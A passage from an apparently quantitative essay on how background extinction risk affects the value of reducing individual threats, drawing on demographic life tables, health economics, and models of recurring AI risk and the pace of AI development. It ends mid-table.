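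The assumption that every dollar is equally effective also makes an even split look worse than it often is. The first million dollars spent on a neglected threat may do much more than the hundredth. *A Theory of Health Investment under Competing Mortality Risks* (Chang, 2002) considers a case in which a hazard is inversely proportional to the money spent on reducing it. If one threat is four times as dangerous as another at equal spending, the best plan is to spend twice as much on it. An even split leaves the total hazard only 11% higher than the best plan does. Spreading money around, which was a mistake in the experiment, may be a reasonable rule for funders who don't know how quickly returns diminish.

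### What happens if cancer is cured?

Demographers have studied the removal of one danger among many for much longer. They use cause-deleted life tables, which estimate how long people would live if one cause of death disappeared and the others continued at the same rate at each age. *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated?* (Keyfitz, 1977) found that eliminating cancer would have added only 2.265 years, or about 3%, to the life expectancy of American men at 1964 death rates, even though cancer caused nearly 18% of deaths when Keyfitz was writing.

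The average gain is small because most people saved from cancer would be old and would soon die of something else, often heart disease. Keyfitz wrote that the value of eliminating any cause of death depends on how long the people rescued would live before another cause killed them. This remaining lifespan is the continuation value in a medical setting. It is substantial for the people who would have died of cancer. If they are about 18% of men, an average gain of 2.265 years per man is more than 12 years for each of them. A commentary from the American think tank ITIF, *Eliminating cancer deaths generate 186 trillion total economic benefits* (2026), reports a similar estimate by the economists Stephen Moore and Tomas Philipson. They calculate that ending cancer deaths in the United States by 2030 would avert 30.7 million deaths over 35 years and save 380 million years of life, or about 12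 years per death.

Removing one extinction threat can lengthen the expected future by a larger proportion than removing one cause of death lengthens a human life. Human death rates rise steeply with age, so people spared one cause of death tend to die of another soon after. Most extinction models instead assume a constant hazard. Removing a threat that made up 18% of a constant hazard would lengthen the expected future by 22%, compared with 3% in the human case. If total risk were 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century thereafter, and the threat made up 18% of it throughout, the gain would be about a third.

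Keyfitz's calculations show that the benefit of reducing death rates depends on how the hazard is spread across ages. If the death rate were the same at every age, cutting it by 1% would raise life expectancy by 1%. If everyone died at exactly 75, cutting death rates by 1% would not raise life expectancy at all. American men were much closer to the second case. A 1% cut in all death rates would have raised their life expectancy by 0.33% in 1930 and by 0.21% in 1964. The gain shrank because medicine had already removed many of the infections that killed people young, and the remaining causes mostly killed people in old age.

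Health funders must also account for the background risk of death when they rank diseases, because diseases kill at different ages. Cancer killed Americans about ten years earlier than heart disease, so preventing a cancer death saved more years. Keyfitz proposed ranking research projects by multiplying the share of a disease's deaths each would prevent by a number that reflects how common the disease is and how long survivors would go on to live. A 1% cut in deaths from heart, circulatory and kidney disease would have raised men's life expectancy by 0.084%, compared with 0.030% for cancer. Rankings of extinction threats that peak in different centuries would need similar adjustments.

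He also warned that his figures were upper limits, because people saved from cancer might be unusually prone to other diseases. If cancer and heart disease both resulted from ageing cells, curing either might achieve little, and research should tackle ageing itself. Extinction threats that share a cause, like those in the earlier example of a great-power war, raise the same problem.

### Does protection from one danger encourage protection from others?

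Cause-deleted life tables assume that removing one cause of death leaves the death rates from other causes unchanged. Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999), in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, argue that those rates may fall, because people respond to being safer. Someone likely to die of one disease has little reason to spend money avoiding another. If a vaccine removes the first danger, avoiding the second becomes more worthwhile. A programme against one disease can therefore also reduce deaths from others.

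An earlier version, *Health investment complementarities under competing risks* (Dow, Philipson and colleagues, 1997), tested this with data from the United Nations' immunisation programme. It found benefits for causes of death biologically unrelated to the vaccines, which suggests that people had changed their behaviour. In *Private health investments under competing risks*, Rossi and Villar (2020) report that the published evidence is an improvement in birth outcomes in sub-Saharan Africa after child vaccination campaigns. They consider this only suggestive, because the campaigns may have included other services that directly improved mothers' health.

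Rossi and Villar looked for the change in behaviour itself. Senegal introduced large subsidies for anti-malaria products in 2009, and a household survey recorded health spending in 2006 and again in 2011. Before the subsidies, parents in high-malaria regions spent less on their children's health than parents elsewhere. Afterwards, their spending caught up, and they became more likely to seek care for other illnesses, such as diarrhoea. The change was stronger where health workers had distributed more bednets, and spending on adults, who are less likely to die of malaria, did not show the same pattern. This is much better evidence than the vaccination study, although information campaigns may explain some of the change.

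For these parents, as for a world facing several extinction threats, the chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each threat. Many families had been spending nothing on their children's health, as the theory predicts if a disease they can't afford to prevent or treat makes other precautions seem pointless. A government might similarly neglect pandemics if it believed that nuclear war was nearly certain. But parents receive much of the benefit of their spending and can see which children fall ill. Governments receive only a small share of the benefit of preventing extinction, and nobody can learn from observing past extinctions. The study shows that people can respond to a reduction in one threat by doing more about others, but it gives little reason to expect that governments would.

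Dow and colleagues' original theory also went further than the product of survival probabilities justifies. If each disease would kill a person at a known age, only the earliest age would matter, so people should spend money to make all the ages equal. Chang showed that this does not hold when the ages are uncertain. Suppose a person faces two constant hazards of 1% and 4% a year. Alone, they would give life expectancies of 100 and 25 years, and together they give 1/(0.01 + 0.04), or 20 years. Removing the smaller hazard adds five years, although the larger one would usually have killed first. Chang also found that protections can compete with each other, because money spent on living longer leaves less for living well.

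### Catastrophes that make people poorer

Background risk can instead raise the value of preventing a catastrophe if that catastrophe would leave most people alive but much poorer. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, measure the value of preventing such a disaster by the largest share of consumption that society would permanently give up to avoid it. In their simplest example, a disaster is certain to halve consumption at a future date. Society would give up 33% of its consumption, now and at that date, to prevent it. If a second, identical disaster is also coming, society would give up 40% to prevent only one of them.

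This happens because poorer people value extra consumption more. Without the second disaster, preventing the first raises future consumption from half its present level to the full level. With the second disaster, it raises consumption from a quarter to a half. That increase is smaller, but it matters more because people have less. This result requires the value of extra consumption to fall quickly enough as people get richer. Martin and Pindyck measure how quickly it falls by relative risk aversion, which is 2 in the example. If it were 1, the two effects would cancel and each disaster could be valued separately.

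Society would give up 40% of its consumption to prevent either disaster alone, but only 60% to prevent both. Suppose that preventing each one costs 35%. Each looks worth preventing on its own, but preventing both is worse than preventing only one. After paying to prevent the first, society has less to spend and a safer future, so it would give up only 33% of its remaining consumption to prevent the second, which is less than the cost.

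A funder who picks the best project and then looks for the next best can miss the best plan. In another of their examples, society would give up as much as half its consumption to prevent one disaster, and preventing it would cost a third of consumption. Society would give up as much as three eighths to prevent each of two others, which would cost a fifth each. If it could prevent only one disaster, it should choose the first. Preventing all three would be better than that, but the best plan is to prevent the two cheaper ones and accept the risk of the first.

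Large numbers of small projects cause the same problem. If society would give up 2% of its consumption to prevent any one of many disasters, and preventing each costs 1.5%, it should stop after preventing 17. Most programmes against extinction are far too cheap for this to matter. The biosecurity programme discussed earlier, for example, would cost about $2.5 billion a year, a tiny fraction of the world's income. The problem could matter for a policy that gave up a large part of economic growth, such as a long halt to a valuable technology.

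Many disasters that people worry about could make the world poorer or end it, so both kinds of background risk may be present. Suppose that Martin and Pindyck's first example also includes a chance, which no available policy can change, that humanity dies out before the future date. The table shows how much society would then give up to prevent one disaster that halves consumption.

| Other dangers | Share of consumption society would give up |
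|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| A second disaster that halves consumption | 40% |
| A 50% chance of extinction | 25% |
| Both | 33% |

The chance of extinction lowers the value of prevention because there may be nobody left to benefit, and the second disaster raises it because the survivors would be poorer. With these numbers, the two effects cancel exactly. If the chance of extinction were 10%, society would give up about 39% with the second disaster and 32% without it, so the risk of poverty would have the larger effect.

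## Does the same correction apply when a threat returns in every deployment period?

Yes, the same correction applies. Reducing the risk in one period is still worth the size of the reduction multiplied by the continuation value. But unless the intervention also removes the threat from later periods, the threat adds to the background risk and so lowers the continuation value.

The danger from AI may return in every deployment period, the time when one generation of systems is in use, because companies keep replacing each generation with the next. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how quickly to develop AI, gives two reasons to expect new danger in each period. A system has more chances to act against its developers' intentions the longer it stays in use, and a stronger successor has properties that nobody knows yet.

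### One-off threats, endless threats and threats in between

Suppose AI poses a 5% risk of extinction in a deployment period, other dangers add a background risk of n per period, and v is the value of one period. If the AI threat occurs only once, only the background risk remains afterwards, so surviving the period is worth v/n and removing the threat gains 0.05v/n. That gain is 50v at a background risk of 0.1% per period and 0.33v at 15%. If the threat returns in every period and the background risk is 0.1%, the earlier formulas give a gain of only 0.98v for removing it from one period, but 980v for removing it from all of them.

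At the low background, removing the threat once is therefore 51 times as valuable if it never comes back as it is if the threat recurs for ever. At the 15% background, the gain is 0.33v for a one-off threat and 0.25v for one that recurs for ever. The threat's return makes little difference there because other dangers would probably end humanity within a few periods.

A threat may also return for a while and then stop. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) counts danger only during a period of rapid AI progress and assumes that it then ends, for example because a very capable system still under human control helps make its successors safe.

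Suppose there are ten dangerous deployment periods, followed by a future with only the 0.1% background risk. The total risk in each dangerous period is 5.1%, so the chance of surviving all ten is 0.949^10, or 59%. The future after them is worth 999v. Removing the threat from the first period raises the chance of reaching that future by 3.1 percentage points, which is worth about 31v. The better chance of surviving during the dangerous periods adds 0.4v. Removing the threat from all ten periods raises the chance of reaching that future from 59% to 99%, which is worth about 397v, or 400v with the dangerous periods included.

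The table shows how the two gains change with the length of the series, at a background risk of 0.1% per period.

| Deployment periods with the threat | Chance of surviving them | Gain from removing it from the first | Gain from removing it from all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50v | 50v |
| 10 | 59% | 32v | 400v |
| 50 | 7% | 4.8v | 909v |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.3v | 975v |
| No limit | 0% | 0.98v | 980v |

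With ten dangerous periods, protecting the first is worth more than half as much as removing a one-off threat. With 50, it is worth only a tenth as much, because humanity would probably go extinct in one of the other 49. In *The expected value of the long-term future*, Sittler (2018) works through a similar case in which the risk is 10% per century for ten centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards. Eliminating the risk in the first century adds about 39 centuries to humanity's expected future.

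The threat could also fade gradually. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008), a paper on how anything from data to a civilisation might last indefinitely, extends the earlier example of a hazard that halves each century to any steady rate of decline. If each period's hazard is a fraction c of the one before, the total risk over endless periods equals the risk over 1/(1 − c) periods at the starting level. A 5% threat whose hazard falls by a tenth each period is therefore as dangerous as ten periods at 5%, which gives humanity a 60% chance of surviving it for ever, ignoring the background hazard.

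### Why protecting ten periods is worth more than ten times as much

In the ten-period example, protecting every period gains nearly 13 times as much as protecting one. Reaching the safe future requires surviving every period, so removing the threat from any one period multiplies the chance of getting there by about 1.053. The first removal adds 3.1 percentage points to a 59% chance, and the tenth adds five points to a 94% chance. Protecting one period therefore makes protecting another more valuable, just as protecting against one threat makes it more valuable to protect against another.

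The gain from making one generation of AI systems safe therefore depends on whether the others are safe. In the ten-period series, the gain is about 32v if the other nine generations keep their 5% risk and 50v if they are safe. In a series of 50, it is 4.8v if the others are dangerous and 48v if they are safe. As long as the background risk is low, the gain hardly depends on which generation is made safe.

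Permanent cuts in risk have increasing returns too, because halving a constant risk is worth more when the risk is already low. The forum essay *Should we prioritize long term existential risk* concludes from this that people should put more effort into institutions that would keep risk low.

However, spending more may not bring increasing returns, even if each further percentage point of risk removed is worth more than the last. Sittler relays Ord's warning that removing a point probably becomes much harder when few remain. In the ten-period series, the last removal is worth only 1.6 times as much as the first, so a moderate rise in cost would cancel the advantage.

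High background risk can also reverse the pattern. If background risk is 15% per period during and after the ten periods, removing the threat from the first period gains 0.26v and removing it from all ten gains 1.49v, less than six times as much. Even with the AI threat gone, humanity would have only a 23% chance of reaching the tenth period, so protection in that period would often come too late.

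### Centuries, months and model generations

Forecasters usually give background risk per century, while a generation of AI systems may be in use for only months, so combining the two requires converting them to the same unit of time. If a deployment period lasts six months, a century contains 200 of them. A background risk of 0.1% per period, or about 0.017% per month, then amounts to 18% per century, close to the pessimistic estimates of total risk.

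The next table gives the gains in expected years of human survival for the earlier ten-period series, in which each period lasts six months and carries a 5% AI risk.

| Background per century | Background per six months | Chance of surviving the series | Gain from protecting one period | Gain from protecting all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.1% | 59% | 16 years | 200 years |
| 1% | 0.005% | 60% | 310 years | 4,000 years |
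| 0.1% | 0.0005% | 60% | 3,150 years | 40,000 years |

The background hazard hardly affects the chance of surviving the series, because other disasters are unlikely within five years. But it determines how long humanity can expect to last afterwards, so lowering it from 18% to 0.1% a century makes each gain about 200 times as large. Someone could therefore reasonably leave it out when estimating only whether humanity survives the next few generations of AI, but not when calculating the value of that survival.

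Mixing time units can cause a large error. Suppose the background risk is 15% per century and AI poses a one-off 5% risk over six months. Removing the AI risk gains about 31 years. Treating the 15% as the risk for every six months would instead give 0.33v, or two months. The value of one period, v, also needs converting, since 50v means 25 years when a period lasts six months and 5,000 years when it lasts a century.

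### When one cause runs through the whole series

The ten-period example treats the risk in each period as independent of the others. But a 5% estimate may partly express doubt about whether AI systems are dangerous at all. Suppose there is an even chance that they pose no risk and an even chance that they pose a 10% risk in every period. The risk in the first period is still 5%. Ignoring the background, the chance of surviving ten periods is

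0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9^10 = 67%,

compared with 60% for ten independent 5% risks. Humanity can go extinct only once, so the total danger is smaller when the risk is concentrated in one possible world.

The table compares four ways the first period's risk could be 5%. The second and third columns leave out the background hazard, but the gains include a background hazard of 0.1% per period.

| Source of the 5% risk | Chance of surviving ten periods | Risk in the tenth, after nine safe ones | Gain from protecting the first period | Gain from protecting all ten |
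|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent 5% each period | 60% | 5% | 32v | 400v |
| 1 in 2 chance of 10% each period | 67% | 2.8% | 19v | 324v |
| 1 in 10 chance of 50% each period | 90% | 0.01% | 0.2v | 100v |
| 1 in 20 chance of certain catastrophe | 95% | 0% | 0.05v | 50v |

In the last row, the threat is a single hidden flaw that may or may not exist. If it exists, it destroys humanity in the first unprotected period, so surviving one such period shows that it does not exist. The whole series is therefore equivalent to a one-off threat, and removing the flaw gains 50v, the same as before. Protecting only the first period is nearly worthless, because the flaw would cause the catastrophe one period later.

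A shared cause therefore makes the series less dangerous overall but temporary protection much less useful. Protecting all ten periods is worth about 13 times as much as protecting only the first if the risks are independent, and about 1,000 times as much if they come from the hidden flaw. A developer who suspected such a flaw would have good reason to look for it instead of relying on extra precautions for one generation.

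A shared cause has the opposite effect on backups, such as the space settlements discussed earlier. Backups are useful as long as one survives, and a shared cause makes it more likely that they all fail together. In a series of deployments, any one can cause extinction, so it is better for the dangers to coincide.

### What does a safe deployment show?

If the same cause determines the risk in every period, surviving the early periods is evidence that the later ones are safe, as with the uncertain hazard rates discussed earlier. With an even chance of no risk or a 10% risk per period, ten safe periods are certain in the first case and have a 35% chance in the second. Surviving them therefore lowers the probability of the dangerous case from 50% to 26%, and the estimated risk in the next period from 5% to 2.6%. After 20 safe periods, the estimated risk is 1.1%.

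Smaller risks take longer to rule out. With a constant 5% risk per period, humanity would have a 60% chance of surviving ten periods, so ten safe periods are weak evidence against a risk of that size. The chance of survival would fall below 5% only after 59 periods, which is almost 30 years with six-month generations.

How much humanity can learn from surviving also depends on where the danger comes from. In one scenario Sittler describes, a few causes, such as wars between major powers and pandemics, produce most extinction risk, so surviving another thousand centuries would be strong evidence that humanity had dealt with them. In another, which Sittler takes from Bostrom, inventing new technologies is like drawing balls from a giant urn. Most are harmless, but a black ball would destroy civilisation. If the urn never runs out, each draw brings a new danger, however many safe draws came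 before. Even if humanity needed only 500 more technologies, each with an independent 1% risk, its chance of surviving them all would be less than 1%.

AI could fit either case. A safe generation of AI systems is good evidence about the next if the main danger is a flaw in how developers train all their systems, but much weaker evidence if the main danger is an ability that no earlier system had.

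Engineers face a milder version of this problem with self-driving cars. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much a car's safe driving in autumn and winter shows about its safety in spring and summer. In their example, an assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in the warmer months. Under the most pessimistic beliefs that fit the assessor's assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide as much evidence as about 120 summer ones. Many more winter scenarios would add little, because the assessor would still be unsure whether the car is as safe in the warmer months.

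The car is the same in both seasons, but a new generation of AI is a different system, often used for different tasks, so an earlier generation's safe record may carry over even less well. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself, such as software updates, for future work.

A long safe record can even mislead. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who suspects that the results of successive tests are linked. If the link is strong enough, a thousand successes may be little better evidence than a few. The paper finds that additional successes can eventually reduce the assessor's confidence that failures are rare, but that this does not happen if the system might contain no faults. Its example is a nuclear reactor's safety system, which may be simple enough to be free of faults, but that would be much harder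 to argue for a large AI system.

Deploying a system in stages is one way to gather evidence at lower risk. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which operators start with limited use of a self-driving vehicle and expand it as evidence of safe operation accumulates. This approach suits dangers that grow with use. It offers much less protection if a single early failure could kill everyone, because no one could learn from it.

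### Protecting one generation or reducing all later risk

The value of a precaution depends heavily on how many deployment periods it covers. Muñoz Morán mentions a law restricting the computing power available for AI that would probably last only five years before a new government overturned it. A shield against asteroids, by contrast, might work for thousands of years. Five years is short compared with a century, but it would cover all ten periods in the six-month series.

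However, a law might only postpone the danger. A law that prevented the 5% risk in all ten periods would gain 400v if AI were safe afterwards. One that delayed the same ten periods by five years, without making them safer, would gain only about 4v, mostly from the extra five years themselves. A delay is worth much more if people use the time to make the later systems safer.

Safety research can have that effect. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) measures knowledge by how much it reduces the hazard, so a fixed amount of new knowledge halves the hazard at every later stage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same approach and assumes that a year of research at the usual level of effort multiplies every later hazard by about 0.36. In both models, a discovery keeps reducing the hazard after the system that prompted it is no longer used.

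The next table applies different kinds of protection to the ten-period series with a 0.1% background.

| Effect on the 5% threat | Gain |
|---|---|
| Halved in the first period only | 16v |
| Halved in the first, with the protection fading by half each period | 36v |
| Halved in the last five periods | 82v |
| Halved in all ten periods | 177v |

Knowledge that halves the threat throughout the series gains 11 times as much as a precaution that halves it once. The same knowledge loses more than half its value if it arrives five periods late, and most of its value if it soon goes out of date. In the third row of figures, late knowledge still helps more than early knowledge that fades quickly. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* assumes in its main calculations that knowledge neither fades nor becomes less useful for stronger systems, but relaxes both assumptions when testing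 how uncertain the results are. A technique that works only because today's systems are weak would be more like knowledge that fades.

Lessons from one threat may also help with others. Sittler reports Ord's suggestion that arms control methods developed for nuclear weapons might help against later dangers. Ord also thought that stable institutions could deal with new risks as they arose. *Should we prioritize long term existential risk* argues similarly for institutions that represent future generations, because treaties and most other current measures seem likely to break down within decades. But its author was only about 60% confident that most efforts to reduce risk are temporary, and gave a one in three chance that such institutions are the best way to reduce long-term risk.

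Whether lasting institutions are better than immediate protection depends on how much risk comes later. A commenter on that essay suggested a one-in-six risk of extinction this century and another one in six over the rest of history. Cutting either risk by a tenth would then raise humanity's chance of long-term survival by 1.4 percentage points, and the author agreed that working on this century's risk would almost certainly be more cost-effective. The author also considered a 10% risk this century and a 90% risk afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then add 0.1 points, while cutting the later risk by a tenth would add 8.1. The difference is large enough to justify work on institutions even if they are quite unlikely to succeed, though the author did not think these numbers were very likely to be right.

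### How people respond to repeated extinction risks

Psychologists have studied repeated threats with games in which a player can go "extinct". In *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave 157 people 100 choices between two lotteries. The safe one paid half a penny on average. The risky one paid an average of five pence to players who survived it, but had a 5% chance of causing extinction. For 90 participants, extinction only prevented further earnings, while for the other 67 it also wiped out what they had already earned.

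The version in which players keep their earnings is closer to the models of humanity's future, since a catastrophe cannot undo the value of past lives. The best strategy is to play safe for the first 56 trials and take the risk in the last 44. The formula v(1 − r)/r helps to explain why. With v at 5p and r at 5%, even an endless run of risky choices is worth only 95p. A risky choice pays 4.25p more than a safe one on average, after allowing for extinction in that trial, but it also carries a 5% chance of losing all later earnings. The risk is therefore worth taking only when those later earnings are worth less than 85p, which happens near the end of the game.

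Participants who could keep their earnings took more risks as the game went on, but did not follow the best strategy closely. At trial 50, when they should still have been playing safe, they chose the risky lottery about 47% of the time. Even so, 23% survived to the end, compared with the 10% expected under the best strategy, because they took too few risks later. Participants who could lose everything came much closer to the best strategy, and 57% survived, compared with an expected 67%.

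*Decision making under extinction risk*, a follow-up with three experiments, found that people generally chose sensible strategies but made some consistent mistakes. They took extra risks to recover losses and responded too little to the size of the stakes. They also undervalued the continuation value by neglecting the future earnings they would lose to extinction.

*People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants faced 100 trials with extinction risks of 2.5%, 5% or 10%. Extinction cost them their whole bonus and any further earnings. They could pay to reduce the risk, and each 2p halved it for the current trial only. Compared with the best strategy, they spent too much on small risks and too little on larger ones, and did not adjust their spending properly from trial to trial, so they went extinct more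 often.

A simplified example shows why participants should spend more on larger risks. Suppose a participant who survives every trial will leave with about £2. Spending 2p to halve the risk in one trial costs 1% of that, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of surviving the trial by more than 1%, which it does when the risk is above about 2%. The participant should therefore halve a 10% risk three times, a 5% risk twice and a 2.5% risk once, which leaves a risk of 1.25% in every case. If the three risks were equally common, this plan would give a 28% chance of surviving all 100 trials, compared with about 1 in 430 without protection. Elga and colleagues' participants also spread their money too evenly, although they were dividing it between simultaneous threats.

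In this experiment, danger in later trials is not a reason to spend less on protection now. A participant who saves 2p will lose it if extinction comes later, so later danger reduces the value of saving and protection equally. A government that spends less on safety, by contrast, can use the money to help people alive today, who keep the benefit even if a catastrophe happens afterwards, so a high risk in later periods weakens its case for paying to reduce the risk in this one.

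## Is it safer to develop AI faster or slower when risk accrues over time?

Slowing AI development gives researchers more time to make systems safe, but it also prolongs people's exposure to dangers that already exist. Which effect is larger depends partly on how much of the danger is state risk and how much is step risk. State risk builds up for as long as AI of a given capability is in use, while step risk comes with each advance, at any pace.

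Suppose that developers working at full pace would need 18 months to reach a safe endpoint, and that state risk and step risk each contribute a hazard of 0.01 a month on the way. The cumulative hazard is 18 × 0.02 = 0.36, so the chance of catastrophe is 30%. At half the pace, the same advances take 36 months. State risk then contributes 0.36 instead of 0.18, while step risk still contributes 0.18, so the total is 0.54 and the chance of catastrophe is 42%. At double the pace, the total is 0.27 and the chance is 24%. Halting permanently would avoid all further step risk, but state risk alone would reach 0.36 after three years and keep growing.

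Faster is safer in this example because nobody learns anything useful from the extra time.

### Spending less time at each level of technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalise the point about state risk. In their simplest model, the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A. Since technology passes each level once, Trammell and Aschenbrenner can add up the hazard over levels instead of dates:

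H = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA,

where Ȧ is the speed of progress at level A. The fraction 1/Ȧ is the time humanity spends there per unit of progress, so each level contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time spent at it. Doubling the speed through a range of levels halves the hazard from that range.

This is true even if the coming levels are more dangerous than the present one. Without the acceleration, people would pass through the same levels more slowly. But because acceleration makes the yearly hazard rise sooner, people living through it might mistakenly conclude that it had made them less safe.

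The benefit of faster progress can be small. In one numerical example, the hazard is 0.1% a year and rising by 2% a year, and technology suddenly leaps ahead by ten years. The leap reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.011, which raises humanity's 65% chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points. If the leap carried a one-off risk of slightly more than 1%, it would do more harm than good.

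Acceleration improves the chance of surviving for ever only if the total hazard over all future time is finite at the faster pace. The total can be infinite even if the hazard falls towards zero. If the hazard is 1% in the first year and falls in proportion to 1/t, the total grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain, although humanity would still have an 87% chance of lasting a million years. If the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t², the total is finite.

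If technology stagnates permanently at a level that carries any risk, the cumulative hazard is infinite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower than it is now, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and enough repetitions of that century would presumably end in catastrophe.

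### Does faster progress make each step more dangerous?

For step risk, speed may make no difference. In an online discussion of the model's first version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter pointed out that in Bostrom's urn analogy, faster growth only draws the same balls sooner. If each new technology has a fixed chance of destroying civilisation, delaying technologies doesn't reduce the total risk unless some of them are never developed.

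Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the step hazard per month proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the monthly hazard but halves the time needed for the same progress, so the total hazard stays the same. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the monthly hazard and doubles the total. This could happen if faster progress meant running more dangerous projects at once than safety teams could supervise.

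When ζ is 2, either halving or doubling the pace in the 18-month example raises the cumulative hazard from 0.36 to 0.45. Full pace happens to be the safest here. If state risk were a hundredth as large, the safest pace would be a tenth of full pace.

The abstract of the December 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper describes the risk-minimising growth rate as typically positive and possibly high. Below that rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes a passage from this version saying that the safest rate can be finite when faster experimentation makes each experiment more dangerous, but stays positive as long as there is any state risk. 2PM concludes that slowing down does not reduce long-term risk. The passage does not support that conclusion, because growth could exceed a finite safest rate, and slowing down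 would then reduce risk. The safest rate could also be positive but very low.

### Will richer societies buy more safety?

The simplest model gives no reason to expect advanced technology to be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner supply one by letting a government give up some consumption to reduce risk. If A is now the most that people could consume and x is the fraction they do consume, the hazard rate is

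δ = constant × A^α × x^β,

with α above zero and β greater than both α and 1. If people consume everything they can, better technology raises the hazard. If they keep consumption fixed and spend all the gains on safety, it lowers the hazard.

At first, people are poor enough to value extra consumption more than extra safety, and the hazard rises with technology. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their lives become more valuable relative to it, so they eventually give up enough consumption to reduce the hazard. Economists call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve for pollution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that faster growth can increase the danger each year but reduce the number of dangerous years before society is rich enough to spend heavily on safety.

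In this model, humanity can survive forever only if relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, is greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set it to 1.5 in a simulation that begins in 1949 and has a hazard of about 0.1% a year today. In the simulation, the hazard peaks at nearly 0.2% a year around the middle of this century, and humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival from today.

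Their formulas imply that the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. Consumption grows by 0.8% a year while technology grows by 2%, because people devote a growing share of what they could consume to safety. This path is a time of perils, but the danger fades much more slowly than in a world that becomes safe after two dangerous centuries.

Spending on safety can also help with step risk. With the simulation's numbers, a brief acceleration after the spending has begun lowers cumulative hazard unless ζ is above 5. But this high limit depends on the assumption that one safety measure can protect against many dangers at once. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens fits that assumption, since its cost does not depend on how many laboratories are doing risky experiments, but protective equipment does not, because every laboratory needs its own.

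### When acceleration is fatal

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result applies to a balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects risk speeds up together. It fails in an example they give where the hazard at time t is A/(1 + t)², with A the level of technology, so technology adds danger while safety improves with time rather than with technology. If A equals the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard is 2 and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving forever. If A equals (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard still falls every year, but too slowly for the total to be finite, and catastrophe becomes certain.

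AI could resemble this example if safety research took a fixed number of years regardless of how fast capabilities improved. The commenter on the first version raised a related argument from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI, and that unsafe AI benefits more from extra computing power. If so, faster growth would bring the danger forward more than the protection.

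The model also relies on governments choosing the best policy, although they can discount the future heavily when they do. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that policy failures could reduce or reverse the benefit of acceleration, and cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that actual policy is far from optimal. *The Economics of p(doom)* points out that a lack of coordination could stop societies from buying safety as they grow richer. In its own calculations for gradual changes in risk, the hazard keeps rising as consumption grows.

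Competition is a likely cause of such a failure. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In large enough markets, the firms race even though each expects success to leave it worse off. More resources per firm always bring advanced AI sooner, but they raise the risk in some markets and lower it in others. The effect of speed on risk therefore depends on what the firms do with the extra resources.

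In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth makes people safer partly by bringing strict regulation sooner, and they do not treat their result as a case against regulation. The result is good evidence against assuming that general economic stagnation is safe, but much weaker evidence about speeding up AI without also speeding up safety research.

### What safety research adds

The economist Li Gan models AI capability and safety research separately in a group of papers from November 2026. Capability, F, runs from 0, when AI can fully automate software engineering, to 1, when it outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* and its companion papers use the hazard rate

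λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × exp(−S).

Here h(F) is the state hazard per month at capability F, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Multiplying k(F) by the pace of progress, Ḟ, gives a monthly rate. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of hazard in the same proportion. A slower pace therefore adds months of exposure to state risk, but lets more safety knowledge accumulate before developers reach the most dangerous systems.

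In Gan's main scenario, developing AI at full speed for 18 months carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. This corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.386. The 75% is a judgement from the AI Futures Project, a research group whose proposals include *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), and Gan chose the parameters h and k to reproduce it. Gan also assumed that half the hazard is state risk and that three quarters of the total hazard arises in the second half of capability development.

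The estimate of safety research's productivity comes from another of the group's judgements, that a strict safety regime would reduce the risk to 40%. Gan interprets this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start. That implies that research at its usual level cuts the logarithm of the hazard by about 0.086 a month, enough to halve the hazard every eight months, though nobody has measured this rate.

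At full speed, the lab in the model uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* considers shifting some of the customers' share to safety, which reduces the services they receive during the 18 months by 11.5%. Keeping safety research at a constant share of about 15% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Doing more of the safety work early lowers it to 51%, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later hazard. Capability research continues at full speed in both cases.

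The table shows the effect of the early safety work for different starting risks.

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Cumulative hazard | Chance with early safety work | Cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
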